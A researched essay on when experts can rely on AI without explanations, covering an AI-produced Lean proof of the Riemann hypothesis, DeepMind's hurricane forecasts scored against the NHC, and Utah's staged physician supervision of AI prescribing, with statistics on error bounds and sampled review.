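Experts often receive a readable paper together with a Lean proof. The Lean proof does not always confirm the paper's argument, although experts may assume that it does. In September, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with the Lean version and finds that the two do not correspond.

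Despite the mismatch with the paper, the theorem in Lean remains proved, because the checker depends only on the formal steps. The written argument may still be correct, but the Lean proof is not evidence for the steps in the paper, which need to be checked separately. In the terms used for medical AI, the paper may be a plausible explanation without being a faithful one.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate written mathematics into formal language faithfully in every case. By their measure, the task is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. Such results concern methods that must work for all possible texts, so an AI could still translate a particular proof correctly, and a mathematician could still compare the two versions line by line. But the results suggest that people should not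 expect a program to make that comparison unnecessary.

Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof. The problem will recur as people write accounts of his argument, because Lean checks the code but not anyone's description of it.

### What the experts accepted

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and said they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. They accepted that the theorem is true but did not yet have the reasons. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

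Their acceptance was warranted in a way that few of the medical experts' decisions were. The doctors had to judge an AI's answer with the same knowledge that had led them to their own, weaker answers. The mathematicians could accept the proof without judging whether the argument looked convincing, because they only had to read one line and trust several independent programs, all of which would almost certainly have rejected a faulty proof. In the joint-accuracy formula, *b*, the rate at which experts follow wrong advice, is close to zero here, and it does not rise when the AI becomes more capable or persuasive.

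Experts could rely on Alpöge's proof without being able to read it, while the reverse was true of a human-written proof released on the same day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

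Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even if nobody understands its proof. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization, including a guarantee for a fast way to test whether a number is prime. If an AI system proved those hypotheses, the results would no longer depend on an assumption.

Sawin could explain which parts of the argument for the unit distance problem are essential, where else the method should work and why earlier attempts failed. Experts cannot yet do this for proofs they cannot read. A certificate settles one question very reliably but gives experts little to build on for the next.

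### Whether a proof has to give understanding

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of this. He cited people's unease in 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Thurston thought that few of them doubted this result, known as the four-color theorem, but that they wanted to understand it as well as know that it was true.

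De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and something mathematicians can share. Historically, they say, mathematicians could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that make it true, and others could then take up and extend those ideas. A proof also gave each reader reasons that did not depend on anyone's word, because a mathematician could, in principle, check it alone.

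De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual defense is that someone could, in principle, turn these proofs into complete formal ones, so many people regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

Hales instead values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science and civilization. In 1998, he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check everything. Hales then led a project that settled the matter in 2014 with a formal proof.

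The argument from independence seems weaker than the argument from ideas. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checks on Alpöge's proof without taking a mathematician's word for it. They have to trust some software and hardware, but a reader of an ordinary paper usually has to trust other people's theorems, as De Toffoli and Duede themselves accept. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups filled thousands of pages across many papers, and most mathematicians who use the result have read almost none of them. A certificate would let these mathematicians rely less on testimony.

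The argument from ideas is harder to answer, because a certificate contains the steps of a proof but doesn't explain its ideas. Those who put certainty first can say that exposition will follow, but that is partly a prediction about how mathematicians will spend their time. If the credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first, few people may take on the long work of explaining it, particularly when AI keeps producing new theorems. Terence Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, says mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion," which includes explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof of a result. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected the Riemann proof to stand but, according to Torres, thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

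Much of the dispute is over the word "proof." Both sides can accept that the theorem is true and that an explanation is worth having. They disagree more seriously about whether mathematicians have finished their job when they have a certificate that the theorem is true but no explanation of why, and so about what journals and universities should reward.

### How far the readers have got

The day after the release, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, and a day later he expanded it to 265 pages. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. According to Rubinstein, the guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but it only reduces the bound to 13 hypotheses, stated in classical language, and proves none of them outright.

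An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and follows much the same route. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line where the real part is ½, that zero would affect certain sums over the primes. The proof shows that, over arbitrarily distant ranges, a combination of these sums stays below a bound too low to allow this effect. So no zero can lie to the right of the line, and the symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left, apart from the known ones.

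Readers can already follow why the ceiling implies the hypothesis. It is harder to follow why the ceiling holds, because that part draws on several of the most technical areas of modern number theory. The guide and the atlas both place the difficulty in the same part, which is some progress, but neither yet explains it in a way a number theorist could check by hand.

The atlas handles the problem that Bastounis and colleagues identified better than a purely written guide does. It links its steps to exact places in the Lean code. Its creators also had Lean's kernel check two of the main implications separately, with the missing estimate stated explicitly as an assumption, so readers can be sure that those two parts of the outline are right. The atlas maps 107 of the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems, although most of the rest are probably routine.

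Other aids are much rougher. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) maps all 175,187 files, using a program to estimate which area of mathematics each file belongs to. The program's labels match a language model's only about half the time. The map can help readers decide where to look, but it doesn't explain the argument.

The biggest advance came from shortening the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a new Lean version of the same theorems. Rubinstein reports that it has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and it passed all his checks, including those run with six kernels. Most of the original's length evidently had little to do with the difficulty of the mathematics. At 50 lines to a page, the readable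 edition would still fill 6,000 pages.

All of this happened within a week, which supports the view that a proof can be explained after it is known to be correct. The public interest also supports this view, since a talk on the proof at Cambridge nearly overfilled the lecture theater, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But shorter code and a good outline do not yet amount to understanding. A better test would be to ask number theorists to predict, before any program has checked, which related problems the method can solve and where it will fail.

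### Readable proofs from AI

The fact that an AI wrote most of the Riemann proof does not by itself make it unreadable. The mathematicians who read the unit distance proof found it clear, and one of them, Arul Shankar, called it a very "human" proof.

Tao sees people's understanding of a proof as a matter of degree. Torres reports that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how well people had understood them. A readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked highest. A readable but incomplete written proof for the Navier–Stokes equations ranked second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, ranked last.

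The Riemann proof is at that end of the range partly because it draws on an unusually wide span of number theory and Alpöge released it before he had worked out a shorter argument. Landymore reports that Alpöge later told readers he had let the proof grow long partly for fun and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. The proof also only had to pass a computer check that did not depend on its length or clarity, and nobody had trained Claude to make it easy for people to check, as OpenAI had trained models to do for school mathematics. The unit distance proof had to convince human readers from the start, so its length and clarity mattered.

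## Hurricane forecasters who rely on a track record

Unlike a mathematical proof, a five-day hurricane forecast can't be checked by a program when it comes out, but five days later everyone can see where the storm went. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) make new predictions every six hours while a storm is active, so they soon find out how accurate an AI model is, even if it gives no reasons.

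Since 2025, hurricane forecasters have used a model from Google DeepMind that predicts a storm's path and wind speeds without explaining its predictions. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, who finds this uncomfortable because "we like to know why you're getting the right answer." The developers don't fully know why either. Forecasters had long assumed that predicting a hurricane's strength required very detailed data, but Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model works well with data 100 times coarser than the data traditional models use, though why it does so is still an open question.

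### How the center makes a forecast

Each official forecast gives the position of the storm's center and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. Forecasters have three hours to prepare it. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer models they use for guidance.

Physics-based models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern how it changes. This takes a supercomputer so long that the latest run often finishes after the forecast is due. For the 15:00 forecast, for example, the main US model's 12:00 run is not ready until about 16:00. The center's software therefore takes the 6:00 run and shifts its predicted track to pass through the storm's actual position at 12:00.

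Statistical models rely on how past storms behaved, and consensus aids combine the results of several models. One consensus aid, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for that model's usual biases. So the National Hurricane Center was already using a formula that relies on models' track records before the new AI models arrived.

DeepMind's model also starts from current conditions, but it uses patterns learned from decades of weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, which makes it practical to run 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

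In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says forecasters began using AI models in operations in late June 2025. The center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids only in 2026, after the model's forecasts had been scored for a season. This resembles Utah's staged supervision of AI prescribing, though the center's forecasters still write every official forecast.

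Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Forecasters use satellite images and measurements from aircraft that fly into the storm to decide which models to favor and how to blend them.

### How the center scores the results

After a storm, the center's specialists reconstruct its path and strength from all the available observations. They call the result the best track. A forecast's track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at the same time, and its intensity error is the difference between the predicted and best-track maximum wind speeds. Cangialosi and colleagues compare the official forecast with the models only on occasions when all of them made a prediction.

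Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the center also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a model that uses only the storm's recent motion and the typical behavior of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day forecasts were off by an average of 61 miles and the baseline by 219, which gives the forecasts a skill of 72%.

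The center's staff draw the best track, so they have a small influence over their own scores. When they smooth out brief wobbles, they can move a position by 5 or 10 miles, but the average five-day error is well over 100 miles. In the ear study, by contrast, the only standard of correctness was the labels that two doctors gave the photographs.

### The AI's record

Cangialosi and colleagues published average track errors for the 2025 season, shown here in ordinary miles.

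| Forecast length | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| 2 days | 57 | 48 | 47 | 45 |
| 3 days | 94 | 77 | 61 | 52 |
| 4 days | 131 | 129 | 90 | 65 |
| 5 days | 194 | 199 | 129 | 100 |

DeepMind's model was clearly better in the Atlantic up to three days ahead and in the eastern Pacific from three days onward. The samples are effectively smaller than the number of forecasts, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors. The Atlantic five-day averages come from 59 forecasts of at most about 11 storms.

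The forecasters did better than the model on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific, their average error was smaller at every forecast length, by 0.7 to 2.7 knots (about 1 to 3 miles per hour). In the Atlantic, the two were close.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, published shortly before these results, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skillful and consistent than any individual model. That may hold over several seasons, but it was not true of track forecasts in 2025.

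Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) published a paper on the model, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, in *Nature* in August. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. Four of the paper's authors work at the NHC, and two of them, Cangialosi and Martinez, also wrote the center's verification report. People who help develop a model may want it to do well, but they have little room for favoritism when the error is the distance between two recorded positions, the one forecast and the storm's actual one.

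The model's lead was larger in 2026. Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through September 6, its track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones.

The 30% figure combines the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. According to Meszaros, the Atlantic had no hurricane until October, so the figure includes Atlantic storms only while they were below hurricane strength. It may reflect the model's performance in the Pacific, where it already had a 22% lead at five days in 2025, more than its performance in the Atlantic, where it was slightly behind.

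### Why forecasters did worse than the model they were using

The forecasters could consult DeepMind's model but still had larger track errors than the model alone, much like the ear doctors who saw the network's labels. This was understandable in 2025, because the model was new, some AI guidance did not reliably arrive on time, and nobody could have known in July that the model would have the best record by November.

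By 2026 the forecasters had that record, but they also had a reason to depart from the model even when they trusted it. Officials order evacuations based on these forecasts, and a predicted landfall that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to act on. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in September 2026, DeepMind's model had substantially smaller track errors than the official forecast. But the model's predicted path jumped around before settling farther east, while the official forecast moved east gradually. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had found the correct track sooner, despite its larger average error.

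The joint-accuracy formula would count the forecasters' caution with Lowell as a mistake because it leaves out the value of a steady forecast. The need for steadiness justifies departing from a model's raw output, but it doesn't show that a person has to make the adjustment, since a program could also smooth the model's track from one run to the next.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, with winds of about 185 miles per hour, and was one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record. Its path was hard to predict because the winds steering it were weak and the models' forecasts differed widely. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here’s What That Means* quotes Lowry as saying that the main US physics model kept predicting the storm would turn out to sea, and that its five-day forecasts missed by an average of more than 500 miles.

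The center's forecasters did not follow that model. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that four days before landfall, the forecasters predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with an exceptionally small track error of about 13 miles. Their five-day errors for Melissa averaged a little over 100 miles, about half the recent norm of 213 miles. DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better, and it beat every other individual model by a wide margin.

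The forecasters predicted storm strength more accurately than every model at all forecast lengths up to four days. Five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only about 45 miles per hour, they predicted about 145. That was 40 too low, but they correctly warned of a very dangerous hurricane. Nearly three days before landfall, they predicted that Melissa would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 storm, the highest category.

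The official forecast was close to the AI's where the AI was strongest and better where the AI was weaker. The forecasters' acceptance of the AI therefore looks warranted, but we can't tell from the scores how much it changed their minds. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the center make a historic forecast, and Hogsett says AI models identified the likely track and intensity very early. To measure the AI's influence, the center would have needed some forecasters to prepare a forecast without seeing the AI's.

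### What forecasters say makes them trust a model

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters from the National Weather Service, the NHC's parent agency, in 2021 and 2022. Each reviewed an experimental AI tool that predicted either large hail or the type of thunderstorm. They read about the tool's method, training, past accuracy and developers, and said whether each piece of information made the tool seem more trustworthy.

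Information about past accuracy did so for 14 of the 16, a description of the AI technique for 13, and information about its training and about its developers for 11 each. The gap between 14 and 13 is too small to show that forecasters value accuracy records more than explanations of how a model works. All nine forecasters who reviewed the thunderstorm tool said that being able to explore its output made it more trustworthy.

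In a survey before the interviews, at least half of the forecasters considered it essential to know how a tool performs, how it fails and what data go into it, both when learning the tool and when using it. Knowing why it works or fails mattered mainly while they were learning the tool. Cains and colleagues' list of what at least half considered essential does not include rankings of the most important inputs or heat maps, the explanations doctors saw in the sepsis and skin disease studies.

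Most forecasters wanted to try a tool themselves before relying on it, however good its published scores. After reading about the hail tool, one forecaster raised their trust rating from 2 to 8 out of 10 but still wanted to use it themselves. Another said that using a new tool once or twice would not be enough: "it's got to be multiple cases that I've used myself."

Forecasters have some reason to trust their own experience over national scores, which can hide poor performance in their region. But that experience is a small sample, and people remember dramatic failures better than routine successes, so a few memorable storms may be worse evidence than hundreds of scored forecasts.

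Cains and colleagues did not ask the forecasters to rank the importance of explanations, accuracy records and their own experience with the tools, and nobody tested whether the forecasters' answers matched their later decisions. The tools were also experimental and new to the forecasters, whereas the NHC's hurricane specialists have now used DeepMind's model for two seasons. No one seems to have done a similar study of those specialists.

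### When a record can stand in for reasons

Hurricane forecasting suits trust based on a track record because it produces many results quickly. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Most contained several predictions that the center could score within five days. A doctor who recommends a treatment may wait years to learn whether it worked, and may see too few similar patients to learn much even then.

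The forecast also doesn't affect where the storm goes, so the center can score its own forecast and the AI's against the same outcome, even when they disagree. Nobody can do this with a sepsis dose or a rejected business proposal, because people see only the result of the choice they made.

A track record is also useful only while the task and the model stay much the same. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, while traditional ones take a year or more. After an update, forecasters have a record for a model they no longer use. Developers can test the new version on past storms, but this is weaker evidence than real forecasts because they may have adjusted the model with those storms in mind.

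Even a long track record shows only how accurate a model usually is. Reasons, at their best, can also show whether today's forecast is one of its bad ones. Without them, forecasters have to look for other signs, such as disagreement between models or a wide spread among the AI's own scenarios. The spread is an imperfect guide. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the scenarios from leading AI models, including one of DeepMind's, did not represent the uncertainty accurately.

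### Storms unlike those in the record

Forecasters most need good predictions for the most extreme storms, but a track record contains the least evidence about them. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second most in any season. A model that fails on 63% of such storms would still have about a one in 20 chance of predicting all three well, so three successes would not rule out a very high failure rate.

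Overall averages can also hide a consistent weakness. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms will become. According to Lowry, the European weather center's AI model was promising at forecasting storms' paths in 2025 but did worse on intensity than a forecast based only on past averages. A forecaster who trusted it on intensity because of its record on paths would have been badly misled.

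Some evidence suggests that AI models do not simply fail in extreme weather. Chalumeau and colleagues compared DeepMind's FGN model with the European center's physics-based forecasts for storms that reached hurricane strength around the world in 2025. FGN predicted the location better for about 90% of 41 storms, and its advantage in predicting the weather was larger around the storms than across the globe. However, it underestimated peak winds. The comparison left out 12 of the 53 storms because at least one of the models had produced too few usable tracks. It may therefore miss some of the worst failures.

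Forecasters have more reason to trust physics-based models in unfamiliar conditions because the equations still apply to an unprecedented storm. But the models solve those equations only approximately and from incomplete observations. The US model's 500-mile errors for Melissa show that a model based on well-understood physics can still produce a bad forecast.

The center can protect itself by keeping both kinds of model in the blend, though this might increase its average error. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's three-day forecasts missed by an average of 77 miles and the European physics model's by 118. If their errors were unrelated, averaging the two positions would reduce the typical error to roughly 70 miles. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would miss by roughly 85 miles, eight more than DeepMind's model alone. Accepting eight more miles of error may be reasonable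 for some protection against a storm that the AI gets badly wrong, but nobody can calculate how much extra error is justified without knowing how often such storms will occur.

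## Prescribing in Utah under supervision that loosens in stages

Utah has physicians check an AI's prescriptions and reduces the checking in stages as they keep approving its choices. This approach, called staged trust-building, relies on physicians' judgment because doctors rarely get clear evidence of whether a prescription was right. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, can compare an AI model's predictions with real storms within days.

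On October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Patients give some medical history and upload photographs of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI assesses the acne and chooses from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Under rules the state calls hard stops, it cannot prescribe pills and must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

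Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes its rules for Nolla for 12 months without endorsing the product. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

### Two accounts of the stages

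The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers Nolla and a similar pilot in physical therapy, describes the stages more precisely than Bruce does.

| Stage | Bruce's account | The state's account |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Second | A physician reviews prescriptions after the AI issues them, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI issues them |
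| Third | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

According to the state, a pilot can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's choices and the AI has missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases." This seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients, which leaves it unclear whether the 500 include the first 100. A severe adverse event suspends the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review.

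### Results from an earlier pilot

Nolla's pilot is too new to have published results, but Utah has been testing a system from the company Doctronic since January 2026. The system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months, when physicians reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

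The 97% figure overstates how often physicians agreed with the AI, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician approved 91 and the second approved six of the other nine. Suppose second physicians are as critical as first ones and would object to nine of the 100. They objected to three of the cases they reviewed, so the other six objections would be among the 91 they did not review. Both physicians would then have approved only 85.

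On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other in 88 cases out of 100, about as often as the first agreed with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, likewise reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. Much of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary variation between doctors.

Whether a pilot advances can depend on how it counts physicians' agreement. Doctronic's system would miss Nolla's 95% target if only the first physician's verdict counted, but would meet it if either physician's approval were enough. Under either method, it would fall short of the targets that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions, which they review before the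 prescriptions go out, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports later figures that journalists obtained from the state. From January through September, patients made 2,317 requests and Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number of renewals reviewed, but 13 is 3% of about 430, so these may largely be the 3% outside the company's 97%. Doctronic reports no adverse events, which is reassuring about the supervised system. But if physicians had to authorize these renewals first, they could have stopped all 13. In a later stage, such renewals would reach patients before anyone reviewed them.

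Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments behind the five-month figures, relying on information the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no evidence in the public materials that the system can see a patient's laboratory results. If neither the AI nor the reviewer sees an abnormal result, both may approve the same unsafe renewal, and their agreement will count in the AI's favor.

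### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review *n* cases and find no serious errors. If the AI makes a serious error with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *p* the solution is about 3/*n*.

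| Reviewed cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. An AI that makes serious errors in 2% of cases would still get through 100 cases without one about 13% of the time, so a clean record of 100 cases is too short to distinguish it from an AI that never makes them. A single serious error would raise the bound to about 4.7% after 100 cases and just under 1% after 500.

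Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. If physicians had reviewed them all and found no serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be about 0.03%, much stronger evidence than the pilot's first two stages can provide. The result Nolla has publicized, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, is that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real-world cases. At that rate, clinicians could disagree with nearly 400 of 10,000 recommendations. Most of those disagreements might be matters of taste, but the bound depends on how many of the recommendations were dangerous.

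The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble the reviewed ones. Doctronic's original agreement let it leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, barely more than one for each drug on its list. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, so a good record with blood pressure drugs no longer counts toward less supervision for asthma drugs.

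### What a sample would catch

In the last stage, physicians see only some of the prescriptions. Suppose Nolla's AI issues 250 a week, and a physician checks 25 at random and recognizes every serious error in them.

| Serious errors per week | Chance of finding at least one in a week | Chance of finding at least one in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.4%) | 10% | 34% |
| 5 (2%) | 41% | 88% |
| 25 (10%) | 94% | More than 99.9% |

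Such a sample would quickly expose a broken system. If a faulty update made one prescription in ten dangerous, the physician would probably notice within a week, but about 25 patients would already have received a dangerous prescription. An error that affects one patient a week would go unnoticed for ten weeks on average. Even when the physician finds one, nine out of ten similar errors will have fallen outside the sample.

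Random sampling is also a poor way to find errors that affect a small group. If one patient in 250 has a skin condition that the AI mistakes for acne, the sample will include such a patient about once every ten weeks. Checking more of the unusual or uncertain cases would help, if somebody can identify them. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients may catch some errors that the sample misses, and the state requires a review of every reported adverse event, but both depend on the patient noticing that something is wrong.

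### Approval and blind second opinions

The 3/*n* bound assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error, but a physician who sees the AI's choice first may miss some. When GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists ended up agreeing with it in about 30% of their assessments. If Utah's physicians missed serious errors at the same rate, only 70% of those errors would be recorded. The bound would then be 4.3% instead of 3% after 100 cases, and 0.86% instead of 0.6% after 500.

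Having two physicians approve each prescription helps most if they miss different errors. If each independently misses 30% of errors, both will miss only 9%. But they see the same photographs and presumably the same recommendation, so they are likely to miss the same errors.

A blind second opinion would require the physician to choose a treatment based on the photographs and history before seeing the AI's choice. Agreement would then be much stronger evidence, since the AI's choice could not have influenced the physician's. Disagreement would be harder to interpret because acne often has more than one acceptable treatment. Another physician could compare the two choices without knowing which came from the AI, and judge whether either was unsafe.

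Blind opinions take more of the physicians' time than approvals do. They show whether a reviewer would have reached the same treatment alone, while approval shows only that the reviewer finds it acceptable, which is what matters most for the patient. Utah could use ordinary approval to protect patients and collect blind opinions on a random subset of cases to find out how far the approvals can be trusted.

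### Whether stages change what experts accept

Doctronic's pilot in Utah had staged supervision from the beginning, but 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board still signed a letter of objection in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that they wanted it stopped.

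Board members argued that each refill calls for a fresh clinical assessment. Their chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. A long run of approvals does not address this objection if the reviewers are assessing the same limited information as the AI.

Relations have since improved. The state set up a working group with the board, and board members helped develop Nolla's pilot. But the state also changed how it consulted doctors, and acne cream is less risky than heart medication, so the improvement doesn't show that doctors respond to a growing record.

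In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested a related question, whether people accept more of an AI's advice when it sometimes gives none. They had people make a series of personal finance decisions online, and randomly assigned them either an AI that advised on every decision or one that sometimes abstained and told users that it advised selectively. The "experts" in the study were people who rated their own financial expertise highly, not professionals.

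Withholding advice on some decisions made self-rated experts more likely to accept the advice they did receive, but tended to make non-experts less likely to accept it. Experts who received advice on every decision accepted less of it as the experiment went on, and withholding some advice reduced this decline.

The design rules out several other explanations. The AI abstained at random, so the experts were not responding to well-chosen abstentions. The advice was equally good in both groups, so its quality cannot explain the difference. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so feedback could not have changed their minds.

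Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Someone confident in her own judgment has to reconcile it with each recommendation, and she has fewer to reconcile when the AI abstains. Abstention doesn't relieve a non-expert, because she then has to decide without help. Their measurements of mental burden fit this account, but they randomly assigned only the kind of AI, not the burden. People who felt less burdened may have been more receptive for some other reason.

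The experiment shows that acceptance of an AI's advice can rise without any new evidence that the AI is reliable. It doesn't test staged supervision directly, because the AI didn't gain more freedom over time. All the advice was appropriate, so accepting more of it was an improvement. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, the same change could increase overreliance, and the experiment can't show whether experts would still reject bad advice.

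If the finding carries over to medicine, Nolla's hard stops might make doctors more receptive, because they would not get recommendations on patients the AI is not equipped to treat. But professionals may differ from people who merely think they know a lot about money.

### The case for stages

Loosening supervision in stages limits the harm while evidence is scarce. If 3% of Nolla's prescriptions were seriously wrong, an immediate launch to 10,000 patients would produce about 300 serious errors. The first 100 patients would have about three, and physicians would have a chance to stop them. Testing on old cases can't fully replace this supervised stage, since real patients may send blurry photographs or leave out a medication.

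Stages also give the state time to correct its own rules. Utah changed how Doctronic's prescriptions count toward the next stage and removed two drugs from the list. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. A regulator who had to approve or reject the system once and for all would have done so without this information.

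The supervision is also proportionate to the risk. Acne creams can irritate the skin, but most mistakes are easy to reverse, and the state says it is less willing to test a use when errors are more harmful or harder to undo. For acne creams, a bound of 0.6% may be good enough. Keeping a physician on every prescription would take time that, as Fadul argues, dermatologists could spend on melanoma.

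### Agreement targets, tired reviewers and updates

Utah sets targets for how often physicians agree with an AI, not for how often it may harm someone. An AI could meet the 95% standard whether its five disagreements in 100 cases were harmless or dangerous, unless the dangerous ones broke a hard stop. The state could instead choose a tolerable rate of serious error and calculate the number of cases from that. A limit of one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 reviewed cases without a serious error, six times Nolla's first 500.

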